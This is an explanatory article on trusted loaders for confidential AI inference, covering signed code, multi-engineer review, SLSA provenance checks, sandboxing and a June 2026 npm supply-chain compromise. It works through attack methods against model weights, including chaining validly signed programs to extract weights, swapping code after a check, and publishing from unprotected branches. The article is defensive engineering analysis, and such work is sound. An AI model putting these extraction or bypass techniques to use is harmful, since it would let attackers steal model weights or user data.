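# Signed code and multi-engineer review as a control on what trusted AI inference software may run

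## What a trusted loader is and why it accepts only signed programs

A trusted loader is a small, isolated program that decrypts an AI model and its users' data and sends work to the chips that run the model. The software around it, which makes up most of a commercial AI service, handles only encrypted data. Because the loader runs code that other parts of the service send to it, it needs a rule for which code to accept. Anthropic's research post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) proposes that the loader run a program only if an automated build system has signed it, and that the build system sign only code that several engineers have reviewed.

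A signature proves that someone used a particular cryptographic key. It is evidence that engineers reviewed the code only to the extent that the rules of the system holding the key ensure that review happens.

### Why the data cannot stay encrypted

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, such as a reply to a user's question. The model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training produced. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper that the AI security company Pattern Labs wrote with Anthropic and that came out with the post.

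During inference, the chip combines the input with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. To multiply a weight of 0.5 by an input of 4 and get 2, it needs the actual numbers. Ordinary encryption turns them into strings of bits whose product is meaningless. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on numbers while they stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference requires. The weights and the user's text therefore have to exist in readable form somewhere, and the designer's job is to make that place as small as possible.

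Model weights and user data are both worth stealing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that cost. He needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model's architecture, which he might work out from the structure of the weights. The prices are two years old, but weights get so much attention because of the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running a stolen one. User data is valuable because people paste proprietary code and business plans into these systems.

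### The design Anthropic sketched

In Anthropic's service, two servers handle readable user text. The API server receives the prompt and turns it into tokens. The inference server runs the model on accelerators, the chips built for this kind of arithmetic, and it alone receives the weights. The post deals only with the inference server. The trusted loader therefore doesn't protect user text on the API server, which needs its own protection.

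An inference server is a large piece of software that engineers change often, and nobody can check all of it to a high standard every time. Anthropic therefore splits it into an untrusted side, which holds most of the code and can change freely, and a trusted side, which is a small loader. The loader runs on a separate virtual machine, a simulated computer. The hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server, keeps this machine isolated from the others. The weights never leave the loader unencrypted. The loader accepts encrypted data, decrypts it, sends it to the accelerator, starts the computation and returns the results encrypted.

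The rest of the server interacts with the loader as if it were hardware, a "virtual accelerator" with no model architecture built in. An engineer can try a new architecture by sending the loader a different program, without changing the loader itself. This keeps the loader small and stable enough for people to examine closely, but it also moves the danger into the programs.

If the loader ran any program it received, an intruder on the untrusted side could send one that copies weights into the reply. Encrypting the reply would not help much, since an intruder with an ordinary customer account could be the person entitled to decrypt it. The program could also look harmless. RAND gives the example of code that reads a single weight by its position. Running it once is harmless, but anyone who can run it enough times can extract the whole model. The loader therefore needs a rule for which programs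 to accept, and Anthropic requires that each program be signed by the company's continuous integration server.

Anthropic claims that if the loader runs correctly, confidentiality holds "no matter what the rest of the system does". This seems true of the untrusted servers, but it cannot be true of the system that signs the programs, which is outside the loader and determines which programs the loader will run.

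Such a loader usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine that the hardware shields from everything else on it, including the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside the environment and can produce signed proof of which code is running there. An administrator with full control of a cloud server can copy its memory but can't read the shielded part of the copy.

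Anthropic says its version falls short of this. Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, the general name for this kind of protection, and methods for sharing encrypted memory between a host and an accelerator were not well established in 2025. For now, Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, so trusting the loader also requires a fair amount of trust in those providers.

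It is unclear how far Anthropic has taken the idea. The company called its post a sketch and said it was too early to forecast specific designs or features, but it also said it was working on a system based on this design for its own use. A web search found no later statement on whether the loader is in production. That is weak evidence either way, because the public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* omits some details to avoid informing attackers about current protections.

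Anthropic has disclosed more about related measures. Its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, a tier of protection that covers theft of model weights by non-state attackers, lists two-party authorisation, change management and limits on outgoing bandwidth. *Frontier Model Security* says the company is implementing two-party controls along with SSDF and SLSA, published frameworks for secure software development and software supply chains. A signing rule would rely on practices like these, but a company can have all of them without having a trusted loader.

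### What the loader checks

The check rests on some standard pieces of cryptography and one piece of ordinary engineering practice.

A **hash** is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common procedure, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-word note or a terabyte of weights. Changing one letter of the note gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same fingerprint.

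A **key pair** is two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The owner keeps the private key secret but can share the public key freely, because computing the private key from it is not feasible. A developer can put the public key in every loader it operates, and a thief who copies it gains nothing.

A **digital signature** ties a file to a key pair. The signer hashes the file and uses the private key to turn the hash into a short string, which is the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. If an intruder alters one instruction in a signed program, the hash changes, the check fails and the loader refuses to run it.

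**CI/CD** stands for continuous integration and continuous delivery, a practice in which servers automatically test, build and package each code change. An engineer's fix might enter the shared source code at noon and become a tested, runnable program ten minutes later, without anyone typing a build command. The pipeline is the whole path from proposed change to signed program. It includes the source repository, the review, the build service that turns source into a runnable program, and the signing service that holds the private key.

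The loader can check only that a program, a signature and a public key match. This check does not show whether engineers reviewed the program. Anthropic writes that signing by the continuous integration server "ensures" that multiple engineers have reviewed any code that runs, but that holds only if the server never signs unreviewed code. If it does so because someone misconfigured a rule or broke in, the resulting signature is just as valid as any other.

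### Whom the control is meant to stop

The first attacker is an intruder on the untrusted servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume he has complete control of every machine outside the trusted environment, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. He can shut the service down or send the loader any request he likes, but he can't get it to run a program of his own because he has no way to sign one.

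A single dishonest employee has the advantage of legitimate access to the source code and knowledge of how the system works. Signing alone does not stop her, because the pipeline would sign her malicious change just as it would an honest one. The review requirement stops her, because she needs at least one colleague to approve the change.

An outsider using a stolen employee account has the same access to the pipeline as the employee. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from people posing as insiders, and stopping them is probably the more common use of a two-person rule. The rule is weaker against an attacker with several accounts, who can propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. To counter this, RAND suggests a delay of at least 24 hours between proposal and approval for changes to the code through which people reach the weights, so that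 the real account owners, or anyone else, have a chance to notice.

The control does not stop two engineers who collude, an attacker who has taken over the pipeline, or one who finds a bug in the loader. It restricts code but not prompts, so a customer can train a copycat model on millions of replies while using a properly signed program as intended. It also protects only the copy of the weights that the loader handles. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an insecure backup may defeat the control's purpose.

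Signing also protects Anthropic's model weights better than it protects customers' data. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) distinguishes three parties to inference: the company that owns the model, the user who owns the data, and the cloud provider that runs the machines. When Anthropic signs programs that handle its own weights, it is protecting itself, but customers may want their data protected from Anthropic too. The whitepaper says that if the model owner builds the trusted software alone, the user cannot be sure that the owner has not added a way to read the data. Anthropic says it is exploring one possible remedy, in which other parties check the code and run their own key servers.

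### The requirement in RAND's report

The demand for signed code in the trusted environment predates Anthropic's sketch. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed about thirty experts and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system at each level could probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
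| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable nation-states |

RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, and therefore in SL5, because each level includes all the controls of the levels below. The trusted execution environment (TEE) must resist physical attack, and the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside it and stay there. RAND also specifies that the TEE "will only run prespecified and audited signed code." That code may decrypt the weights, run inference and output the model's response, but it may not output the weights, the key, or anything else that did not come directly from the model.

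RAND qualifies the whole item with "when available" because in mid-2024 it considered confidential computing on AI chips too immature for production. The sentence about code does not specify a number of reviewers. The requirement that at least two people approve changes to sensitive code comes from the SL3 access controls, which SL4 inherits. A pipeline that signs only code that several engineers have reviewed combines the two requirements.

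The design does not fit RAND's SL4 wording perfectly. "Prespecified" suggests a fixed body of code that somebody has audited in advance. Anthropic's loader is fixed, but it accepts an open-ended stream of programs, so the routine review of each change has to take the place of the audit. Whether it can depends on how good the review is. The 2025 sketch also leaves physical security to the cloud provider and has a separate key server hold the keys, so as it stands it does not meet the other two SL4 conditions.

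RAND describes its levels as informational benchmarks, not a standard. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They agreed overwhelmingly on confidential computing, however. The 2025 whitepaper repeats RAND's requirement in nearly the same words, but it is hardly independent support, since Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

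Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) later made the requirement more specific in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. They apply it to all code that runs on accelerators with access to the most sensitive models, including the small compiled routines that make up a workload. They also forbid interactive coding in that environment, so a researcher could not type an experiment straight into a machine that holds the weights. They warn of a risk that RAND's sentence does not mention. A compromised host might leak data by running operations in a particular order, even if each operation is signed and harmless on its own. Thiergart and colleagues say that current implementations lack a defence against this.

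### From a code change to a decryption key

Suppose an engineer finds a faster way to multiply matrices and wants the accelerators to use it. In this kind of system, her work goes through six steps.

1. **Change.** She proposes new source code to the repository.
2. **Review.** Other engineers read the change and approve it. Without their approval the repository does not let it in.
3. **Build.** The build service turns the approved source into a runnable program.
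4. **Signature.** The signing service computes the program's hash and signs it with the private key.
5. **Acceptance.** The untrusted inference server passes the program to the trusted loader, which checks the signature and any other conditions in its acceptance rule, then runs the program or refuses it.
6. **Key release.** The key server gives decryption keys only to a machine that can prove, through hardware attestation, that it started the approved loader.

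The last step concerns the loader, not her program, and on a running system it has usually happened before her program arrives. The other five steps still depend on it, because without it an intruder could start a copy of the loader with the signature check removed and ask for the keys.

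## Writing the rule by which the loader accepts a program

The loader must decide whether to run a program next to the weights using only a file from an untrusted server and the records that come with it. It has no access to the source code, the review or the build. Most mistakes in this decision involve a genuine signature that belongs to different bytes from the ones that run, or to a program that engineers meant for a test machine.

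### The check, step by step

Suppose the pipeline has just signed the engineer's faster matrix-multiplication program. With the program comes a manifest, a short file that describes it. Anthropic has not published a format, so this one is invented for illustration:

```
name      matmul-fast
sha256    9f2c...e41a
purpose   production inference
chip      accelerator model B
version   37
```

The pipeline signs the manifest. Because the manifest contains the program's hash, one signature covers both files. The loader then takes six steps.

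1. Copy the program and the manifest into memory that only the loader can write to. If the loader works from memory it shares with the untrusted server, an intruder there can swap the program after the check and before the run.
2. Hash every byte of the copied program. A loader that accepts the server's word for the hash will also accept a genuine manifest with an intruder's program attached.
3. Verify the signature on the manifest with a public key built into the loader, then compare the manifest's hash with the one from step 2. If the public key arrives with the program, an intruder can create his own key pair, sign his program and send the matching key along.
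4. Check that the purpose and the chip in the manifest match this machine. Without this step, an intruder can take a memory-dumping tool that the pipeline quite properly signed for test machines and run it in production.
5. Check that the version is not below a set minimum. A signature never goes stale by itself, so an intruder could otherwise bring back last year's program along with its known bug.
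6. Run the bytes from step 1. If the loader fetches the program again by name, it may check one file and run another.

Until step 3 succeeds, the loader is handling input from a possible attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that parsing bugs could let the attacker run arbitrary code inside the trusted environment. The loader should therefore verify the signature over the manifest's raw bytes before it parses any field. The two organizations also note that a hash function prone to collisions allows forged signatures. Here, an attacker would get a harmless program signed, then substitute a harmful one with the same hash.

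Building the public key into the loader also makes the key part of what the machine measures at start-up. If an intruder replaces the key, the measurement changes and the key server withholds the decryption keys. A public key in a settings file beside the loader lacks this protection unless the measurement covers that file too. However, changing a built-in key requires releasing a new loader.

Apple limits where some of its signatures count. Its computers can load extra trust caches, which are lists of approved code, while running. Apple signs some of these caches to work on any device and others to work on only one. The cache for its field-diagnostics software is tied to one device. This restriction seems right, since the software runs with high privilege and would be useful to an intruder on other devices. A developer could likewise sign its own diagnostic programs for one named machine.

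A system can easily end up running something other than what it checked. *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes an acceptance check in use at Block, a financial technology company. The check examines container images (packaged programs) before Kubernetes, which schedules them across servers, lets them run. Block's engineers warn that a tag, a movable label such as "latest", can point to something different from what people reviewed. They also cache each result under the image's address for up to an hour. This is harmless if the address contains the image's hash, as in their example, but if it contained only a tag, an approval up to an hour old could cover new contents.

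The program's bytes must also stay unchanged after they reach the accelerator, and no other code may be added there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list flaws that would let an attacker sideload other programs onto the chip, where they could read confidential memory. The loader would not check those programs against the acceptance rule.

The rule also has to cover cases where the check can't finish. Block allows ten seconds to check all the images in a request and has Kubernetes refuse the request if the check fails. The check depends on two Amazon services, one that stores the signatures and one that verifies them, and either can slow down or become unavailable. Block therefore caches permanent errors, such as a missing signature, but allows retries after temporary ones, such as a network timeout. A timeout can leave some images without a result, so the policy has to treat a missing result as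 a refusal. A trusted loader that holds the public key and receives the signature with the program avoids most of these problems because it needs no network call.

### Three kinds of rule

The steps above leave open how much a signature should count for. A developer can choose among three rules.

| A program may run if | Cost | Mistakes it permits |
|---|---|---|
| its hash is on a list of approved hashes | An update to the list for every release | A wrong or outdated entry |
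| one trusted key signed it | Almost nothing per release | Anything that key ever signed, including test builds and code from the wrong repository |
| a trusted key signed it and its provenance record meets stated conditions | More code in the loader, and conditions that someone must maintain | A false record from a compromised build service, or a condition that is too loose |

A list of hashes comes closest to RAND's demand for "prespecified" code. Anyone can count the programs allowed to run, and deleting a line withdraws a program. But if the list is inside the loader, every new program requires a new loader with a new measurement, which the key server must approve. That might suit a company that changes its programs twice a year, but one that changes them daily would keep the list in a separate signed file and so still depend on a signing key. An engineer who approves a new line also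 sees only a 64-character hash, and she can't tell whether it matches the source she read unless she builds the program herself.

The one-key rule moves every decision to the signing service. The purpose and version fields narrow the rule somewhat, but if the service signs both a program built from the protected repository and one that an engineer built from her own copy, the loader still cannot tell them apart. The rule is therefore safe only if the service uses the key solely to sign reviewed production programs, but people tend to find new uses for a signing key that already works.

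The third rule adds the provenance record, a signed statement of the program's source, builder and settings. A later section covers how the record is made. In Block's example, the build metadata records the repository, the build number, the source revision, the branch, whether that branch is the default, and the build system. A policy can then require, for example, that the program came from a branch that accepts only changes with two approvals.

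SLSA's *Build*, part of the supply-chain framework that Anthropic says it is implementing, notes that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". The first recommended check is that the builder is on a list of trusted builders. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* adds checks of the signature on the provenance, the build type and the external parameters, and says that the last two must match what the verifier expects.

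External parameters are the settings that the person starting a build can choose. Suppose an engineer builds fully reviewed source with one such setting, `debug`, turned on. The build service accurately records `debug=true` and signs the record. A loader that checks only the record's signature would accept the program, even though it may print its memory. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, a vendor's guide, says a verifier must compare these parameters with expected values, because a signature on the record doesn't make them trustworthy. The guide also says the record should contain the revision that the builder fetched, not just a branch name, because the branch may later point to a different revision.

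An attacker can then target the expectations themselves. Anyone who can edit the line naming the approved repository can point it at their own, and every later check will pass. SLSA suggests either requiring two authorised people to approve such changes or preventing them entirely by permanently binding the program's name to its repository. A permanent binding is safer, but when somebody reorganises the repositories, new releases will stop loading until engineers ship a new loader.

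The signing service, instead of the loader, could read the provenance record, apply all the conditions, and sign only if they hold. The loader would then have only one key to check. That keeps the loader small, but an attacker who takes over the signing service can bypass every condition. A sensible compromise for a loader that holds valuable weights is to check a few short fields itself (builder, repository, purpose and version) and leave the longer comparison to the signing service. Either way, the record can show that the source came from a protected branch, but not that two people read it.

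### What counts as a program

An acceptance rule covers only the files that someone has classified as programs. A useful starting point for that classification is NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, which requires any component that can access readable weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to be inside the hardware attestation boundary. The acceptance rule should also require a signature for any file that can determine where the weights go, even if it never touches them.

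Compiled chip code is the easy case because it reads the weights directly, but code generated at run time is harder. Many machine-learning frameworks produce chip code while the service is running, once they know the size of the input. If that happens on the untrusted side, the code has no signature and the loader must refuse it. Engineers can compile a version for every input size they expect and have the pipeline sign each one, but this creates many more files and wastes some computation when an input falls between sizes. They can also put the compiler inside the trusted side and sign what goes into it, but a compiler is a large program, and the design depends on a loader small enough for people to examine.

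Scripts raise the same problem. A signed Python interpreter will run any Python file, so signing the interpreter gives little protection if the untrusted side supplies the file. The pipeline must either sign the scripts too or exclude the interpreter. Apple left similar tools, the remote shell and the interactive debugger, out of Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on its own servers. In a passage that Gruber (2024) reproduces, the company explains that its code signing would already have stopped those tools from loading additional code, but it judged that open-ended access would still give attackers too many ways to attack the system.

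A careful rule most often fails on configuration, because a setting looks like data. For example, a signed server program may have an option to record requests so that engineers can find faults. The program is fine with the option off, but if the untrusted side can turn it on, the same signed bytes write users' prompts to a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists payload logging by the application among what confidential computing does not prevent.

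A case from 2026 shows that covering a setting cryptographically may not be enough either. *Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of providers, reports that on the service RedPill every model under the Phala name started from a development image. A setting in the launch script let the operator log in to the machine remotely. The launch script was part of the measurement, so hardware attestation would have reported it accurately, but the operator could still log in. Somebody has to read the settings as well as the code and decide that they are acceptable.

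The signed manifest can state which settings the untrusted side may choose and within what range, such as a batch size from 1 to 256 or a maximum reply length, so two engineers don't have to approve every change to a timeout. The loader refuses any value outside the range and any setting the manifest does not mention. Settings that affect logging, debugging, network destinations or memory access stay fixed in the signed part.

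Some model file formats can carry code. Python's pickle format, which engineers have long used to save models, contains instructions that Python runs while it opens the file. A loader that opens an intruder's pickle file therefore runs the intruder's code without applying the acceptance rule. Formats that hold only numbers, names and dimensions avoid this problem, although the code that reads them can still have bugs.

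The model's architecture belongs in the same group, though less obviously. Pattern Labs and Anthropic define it as essentially the order and layout of the mathematical operations, which makes it a program. In their reference design, the architecture reaches the trusted environment encrypted, together with the weights. Encryption hides it from outsiders but doesn't show that anyone reviewed it. Someone who can encrypt files for the loader but can't get a program signed might therefore write an architecture whose last operation copies weights into the reply. Anthropic's own sketch partly avoids this problem because the architecture arrives in the signed programs.

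Prompts can remain unsigned because, in a sound design, they can change the model's answers but not which operations the loader runs or where the results go.

### Harmless programs in a harmful order

Even if every program, script and setting carries a good signature, the untrusted server still decides which programs to call, when, and on what. The following example is the author's own analysis and does not describe a known attack. It uses three programs that any reviewer would pass:

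- `load` decrypts a named part of the weights into a buffer, a reserved stretch of the accelerator's memory.
- `copy` copies the contents of one buffer to another.
- `output` encrypts the contents of a buffer and returns them to the customer.

In normal use, the server calls `load` to put the weights in buffer A, and other programs compute a reply in buffer B. Then `copy` moves the reply to buffer C and `output` sends it. An intruder on the server skips the computation. He loads part of the weights into A, copies A to C, and outputs C. The loader checks three signatures, and all are valid. If he also has a customer account, he can decrypt what comes back. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, so at one gigabyte per request he has it all after a thousand requests.

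No reviewer made a mistake here, because no single change contained the attack. Removing `copy` doesn't help much, since a caller can also extract the weights with arithmetic. For example, if a block of weights has the rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), multiplying it by the input (0, 1) gives (5, 3), which is its second column. A caller who can choose the input to a multiplication program and output the result can therefore read the weights one column at a time. Thiergart and colleagues' warning about running signed operations in a harmful order applies to this kind of interface.

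One defence is to have the loader attach a label to every buffer and enforce rules about the labels. `load` marks its destination "weights". `copy` gives its destination the same label as its source. `output` accepts only buffers marked as a reply for the customer who made the request.

| Call | Signature | What the loader does with labels |
|---|---|---|
| `load` layer 1 into A | Valid | Marks A "weights" |
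| `copy` A to C | Valid | Marks C "weights" |
| `output` C | Valid | Refuses, because C is not a reply |

Every legitimate reply also depends on the weights, so if the loader marks anything computed from weights as "weights", no reply can leave. Some program must therefore have permission to change the label. A natural candidate is the program that takes the model's final scores, chooses the next token and marks that token as part of the reply. Reviewers can then concentrate on this program and perhaps a handful like it.

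Google has built a similar framework for data in general, called Encrypted Zone. Google's *System overview* describes a small open-source core that runs inside a trusted execution environment and controls all data flows between the programs it hosts. The core uses sensitivity levels such as public and user-private. A closed-source program that has taken in private user data can send it out only in encrypted form to the user who owns it, or through audited code that is allowed to change the data's level. Google calls this audited code "ratified" and requires it to be open to public verification.

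Labels on accelerator buffers are only as reliable as the limits on what memory each program can access. If a multiplication program can write past the end of its output buffer, it can put weights in a buffer marked "reply" without the loader detecting it. A caller could also leak weights through his choice of arguments, for example by running the token-choosing program on a buffer of raw weights instead of the final scores. The program returns the position of the largest number, which reveals at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, so collecting a terabyte this way would take some 470 billion tokens. The labels are meant to prevent even a leak this slow, but they would do so only if the loader gave final scores a label of their own.

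The stricter defence is to fix the sequence of calls. Engineers write the whole computation, from loading the weights to returning the reply, as one signed plan that specifies the buffers for each call. The loader accepts only the next call in the plan. The untrusted server can choose only whose encrypted prompt to process and, within a limit, how many tokens to produce. It therefore can't output the weights directly after loading them or point the token-choosing program at the wrong buffer.

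A fixed plan makes the server less flexible. A modern inference server groups requests from many customers, reuses earlier results and constantly changes its schedule. With a fixed plan, each new scheduling idea has to go through review and signing, whereas Anthropic's split was meant to let most of the server change freely. A workable compromise is probably a small set of signed plans for the computation itself, which the server may start in any order, with labels to keep different customers' buffers separate. Limits on outgoing data, discussed in a later section, would slow whatever still gets through.

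Anthropic has not published how its loader deals with this, and neither its post nor the whitepaper covers the order of calls or their arguments. The whitepaper does set the goal that the trusted program do nothing with decrypted weights beyond what inference absolutely requires. That goal would exclude the attack, but the whitepaper gives no mechanism for enforcing it across a series of separately signed programs. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential inference, still refers to Anthropic's publication as a "high-level design". Anthropic may well have solved the problem internally. But the claim that confidentiality holds whatever the rest of the system does needs a rule of this kind, because signing the individual programs doesn't provide one.

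### Sandboxing code that nobody has reviewed

All of this assumes that the developer can review its inference code. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential-computing software, assumed the opposite in the 2024 documentation for its product Continuum. Continuum's inference code came from outside projects such as vLLM and Hugging Face's TGI, which update often. The company considered it impractical to review that code regularly or to include it in hardware attestation, so it confined the code instead.

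Continuum runs on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts. Inside each one, a small fixed operating system runs the inference code in gVisor, a sandbox that handles the code's system requests in place of the real operating system. According to the Edgeless Systems documentation for version 1.2, the operator can start and stop inference containers through a management interface. Hardware attestation covers the operating system around the sandbox. The code inside can communicate only with the GPU and with a proxy, which decrypts incoming requests and encrypts replies. Edgeless Systems' *Overview* for version 1.4 describes the same arrangement, with the proxy as the code's only connection to the outside world.

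If the sandbox holds, malicious inference code cannot write a user's prompt to disk or send it to a server of its choice. But the code still controls what the language model's replies contain, and the sandbox has to let those replies out. Code that serves two customers could keep a prompt from one in memory and include it in a reply to the other, and the proxy would encrypt that reply as usual. Code with access to secret weights could send them out the same way, a piece per reply.

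The 2024 description may no longer match what the company sells. Bittner's *Apple Private Cloud Compute* gives the same argument for sandboxing in Privatemode, Edgeless's later product, and Edgeless Systems' *AI model protection* still describes the Continuum sandbox. But Edgeless Systems' *Confidential AI* says that hardware attestation lets a client verify exactly which model, runtime and configuration will process a request. Taken literally, that includes the inference code that the 2024 documentation left out. These accounts are consistent if Privatemode now both measures and confines the code, which would be an improvement. However, *Confidential AI* is a general explanation of the technology, so it is weak evidence of how Privatemode works.

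Sandboxing suits an operator who runs other people's inference code on a model whose weights are public, so theft of the weights is not a concern. The main worry is the company running the machines, and the operator can install an urgent fix to vLLM the same day without waiting for reviewers to read thousands of changed lines. Sandboxing also suits closed-source code that the operator is not allowed to read. It is a poor substitute for review when the weights are secret and the attacker could be a customer, as in the situation Anthropic's loader is designed for.

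The methods can also be combined. Google's framework checks cryptographic endorsements before it starts a program, and still confines the program once it runs. A developer that signs and reviews its own programs could also run them in a sandbox with no network or disk, so that an intruder who exploited a flaw the reviewers missed would have fewer ways out.

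## Requiring review by more than one engineer

A loader can check that a program was built from a protected branch, a version of the source code that accepts changes only under set rules. This check ensures that two people read each change only if the rules require it and nobody can bypass them.

### What "multiple engineers" can mean

Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers "multiple" means or whether the author counts as one of them, so the requirement could mean approval by one person besides the author or by two.

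Requiring two reviewers instead of one matters most when the author of a change is the attacker, because she then needs two accomplices or stolen accounts, rather than one, to get it through. However, every change then takes time from two colleagues, and a small team may not have three people who understand accelerator code.

Google applies the looser rule to most of its source code, requiring approval from at least one engineer other than the author. It describes this policy in its 2024 account of Binary Authorization for Borg, the check that determines which software may run on its servers. A developer with a trusted loader could use the looser rule for most programs and the stricter one for the few that can release data from the accelerator.

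"Two-party control" can also refer to how engineers get access to systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes it as a design in which nobody has standing access to critical production systems, and an engineer who needs access asks a coworker for temporary access. A company could follow this design strictly and still let one engineer change the code alone.

Two reviewers from the same company won't reassure everyone either. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that all parties should be able to audit the trusted program's source, either because the model owner and the cloud provider co-own the code or because they publish it so that customers can read it too.

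### Settings that make the rule binding

SLSA's *Source*, the part of the supply-chain specification that covers source code, requires approval of the final revision, including anything the author added during review. Otherwise, an engineer could get approval for a ten-line change and then add an eleventh line that nobody else has read. Each approval also applies to only one repository and branch, so code that two people approved for an experiment needs another review before it enters the production branch.

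The reviewer should know the code. Google requires the owners of a system to approve changes to it. Without that requirement, the author of a malicious matrix routine could ask a friendly colleague on the website team to review it, and the colleague would probably miss the problem.

The review requirement needs to apply to administrators too. If an administrator can merge a change without approval, or temporarily turn the requirement off, an attacker needs only that administrator's account. SLSA calls for evidence that a control has stayed on continuously. If someone turns it off and adds a change, the period of continuous enforcement has to start again from a later revision. This makes the lapse visible, but it blocks the affected code only if the signing service refuses to sign it.

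Someone can also evade these controls by editing the rules themselves. At Google, a change to a service's policy is a code change and needs review, and so do changes to the service's startup settings. A loader's pipeline should also require review for changes to the build instructions, the list of code owners and the list of accounts that may approve changes. Otherwise an engineer could add a second account of her own to the list of approvers and use it to approve her own change.

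Exceptions to the review rule deserve as much attention as the rule. SLSA lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates outside libraries, from review. In a loader's pipeline, that bot could put code that nobody has read next to the weights. Google says it often lacks equivalent review controls for changes that outside developers make to third-party code. It also uses other controls for some machine-learning code, because engineers change that code too often for a person to review it before each deployment. Google's engineers can also override the check in an emergency, as a later section explains.

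### The SLSA Source Track

Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification introduced the Source Track in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The track has four levels, and each includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What the source system does | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps code under version control, with a fixed identifier for each revision | Which exact source a program came from |
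| 2 | Preserves the branch's history and issues signed records as changes happen | Who changed the code, and when |
| 3 | Enforces the organisation's own technical rules on chosen branches | Which rules applied to a revision |
| 4 | Requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch | That two people agreed to the change |

Only Level 4 requires review. At Level 3 the organisation chooses its own rules, which might require only that the code pass its tests.

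Level 4 is met if the uploader and one reviewer are both trusted people, or if two trusted people review a change that someone else uploaded. A trusted person is a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 therefore matches the looser reading of "multiple engineers". SLSA (2025) noted while drafting the track that organisations may set a higher bar.

The specification says that Level 4 reviews "should" cover security, which is a recommendation, so a reviewer who comments only on variable names still satisfies the level. Level 4 also covers only changes made after the organisation adopts it, so a program signed today may contain lines that one engineer merged alone five years ago. A developer that adopts Level 4 for its loader programs would also have to audit the existing code once.

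### How the signing service can check for review

The source system issues a signed summary for each revision, stating the level that the revision meets. The signing service can use this source summary before it signs a program:

1. Read in the provenance record which revision the build service fetched.
2. Get the source summary for that revision and verify its signature against a preset list of trusted source systems. The list also sets the highest level to believe from each system.
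3. Check that the summary names the same revision, the expected repository and the production branch, and that it records a pass.
4. Check that the summary states the required kind of review.
5. Sign the program only if everything matches, and refuse if there is no summary.

If the service skips the comparison in step 3, an attacker can send a genuine summary for last week's reviewed revision along with a program built from today's unreviewed one.

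Step 4 is awkward in practice because the specification's list of level values that a summary may contain stops at Level 3, even though the track has a Level 4. This looks like an oversight. An organisation can get around it by adding its own property, whose name must begin with `ORG_SOURCE_`. For example, the source system might add `ORG_SOURCE_TWO_REVIEWERS` (an invented name) when two people besides the author have approved. The organisation has to document what the property means, and the signing service has to check for it.

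The signing service could instead read the detailed records behind the summary, which may show who approved the change. It could then require at least one approver from the accelerator team. But SLSA leaves the format of those records to each source system, so this check requires custom code.

SLSA's *Source* allows source to be verified in several places, including the build service when it fetches the code. A loader's pipeline could reasonably check in both the build service and the signing service, so that a mistake in one doesn't remove the check. Both services still have to trust the source system. SLSA's verification instructions assume that an attacker cannot subvert the controls there. An attacker who can may obtain a valid summary for a review that never happened.

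### The Red Hat incident of June 2026

On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm, the registry from which JavaScript developers download code. These versions had valid provenance records even though nobody had reviewed the malicious code.

The attacker used one stolen account on GitHub, the service that hosted the source. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the theft to malware in an extension for VS Code, a code editor, and dates the compromise to 29 May. The main branch accepted only reviewed changes. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), that protection held, and the attacker never touched the main branch.

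Instead, he created new branches, which had no such protection. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026) records the first push at 10:53:06 UTC and pushes to two more repositories within the next 27 seconds. Each push contained a counterfeit file of build instructions that made GitHub's build service start after a push to any branch, request an identity token, and run a script that published the packages. BoostSecurity recovered nine of the branches, none of which had lasted longer than 73 seconds.

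npm accepted the packages through trusted publishing, a feature that lets a project's build service publish without a stored password. According to BoostSecurity, npm checks the organisation, the repository and the name of the build-instruction file, but not the branch. The attacker had given his file the same name as the real one. A project can restrict the branch through an optional setting, and BoostSecurity inferred that Red Hat had not used it, because publishing from arbitrary branches worked. The firm couldn't see the setting itself.

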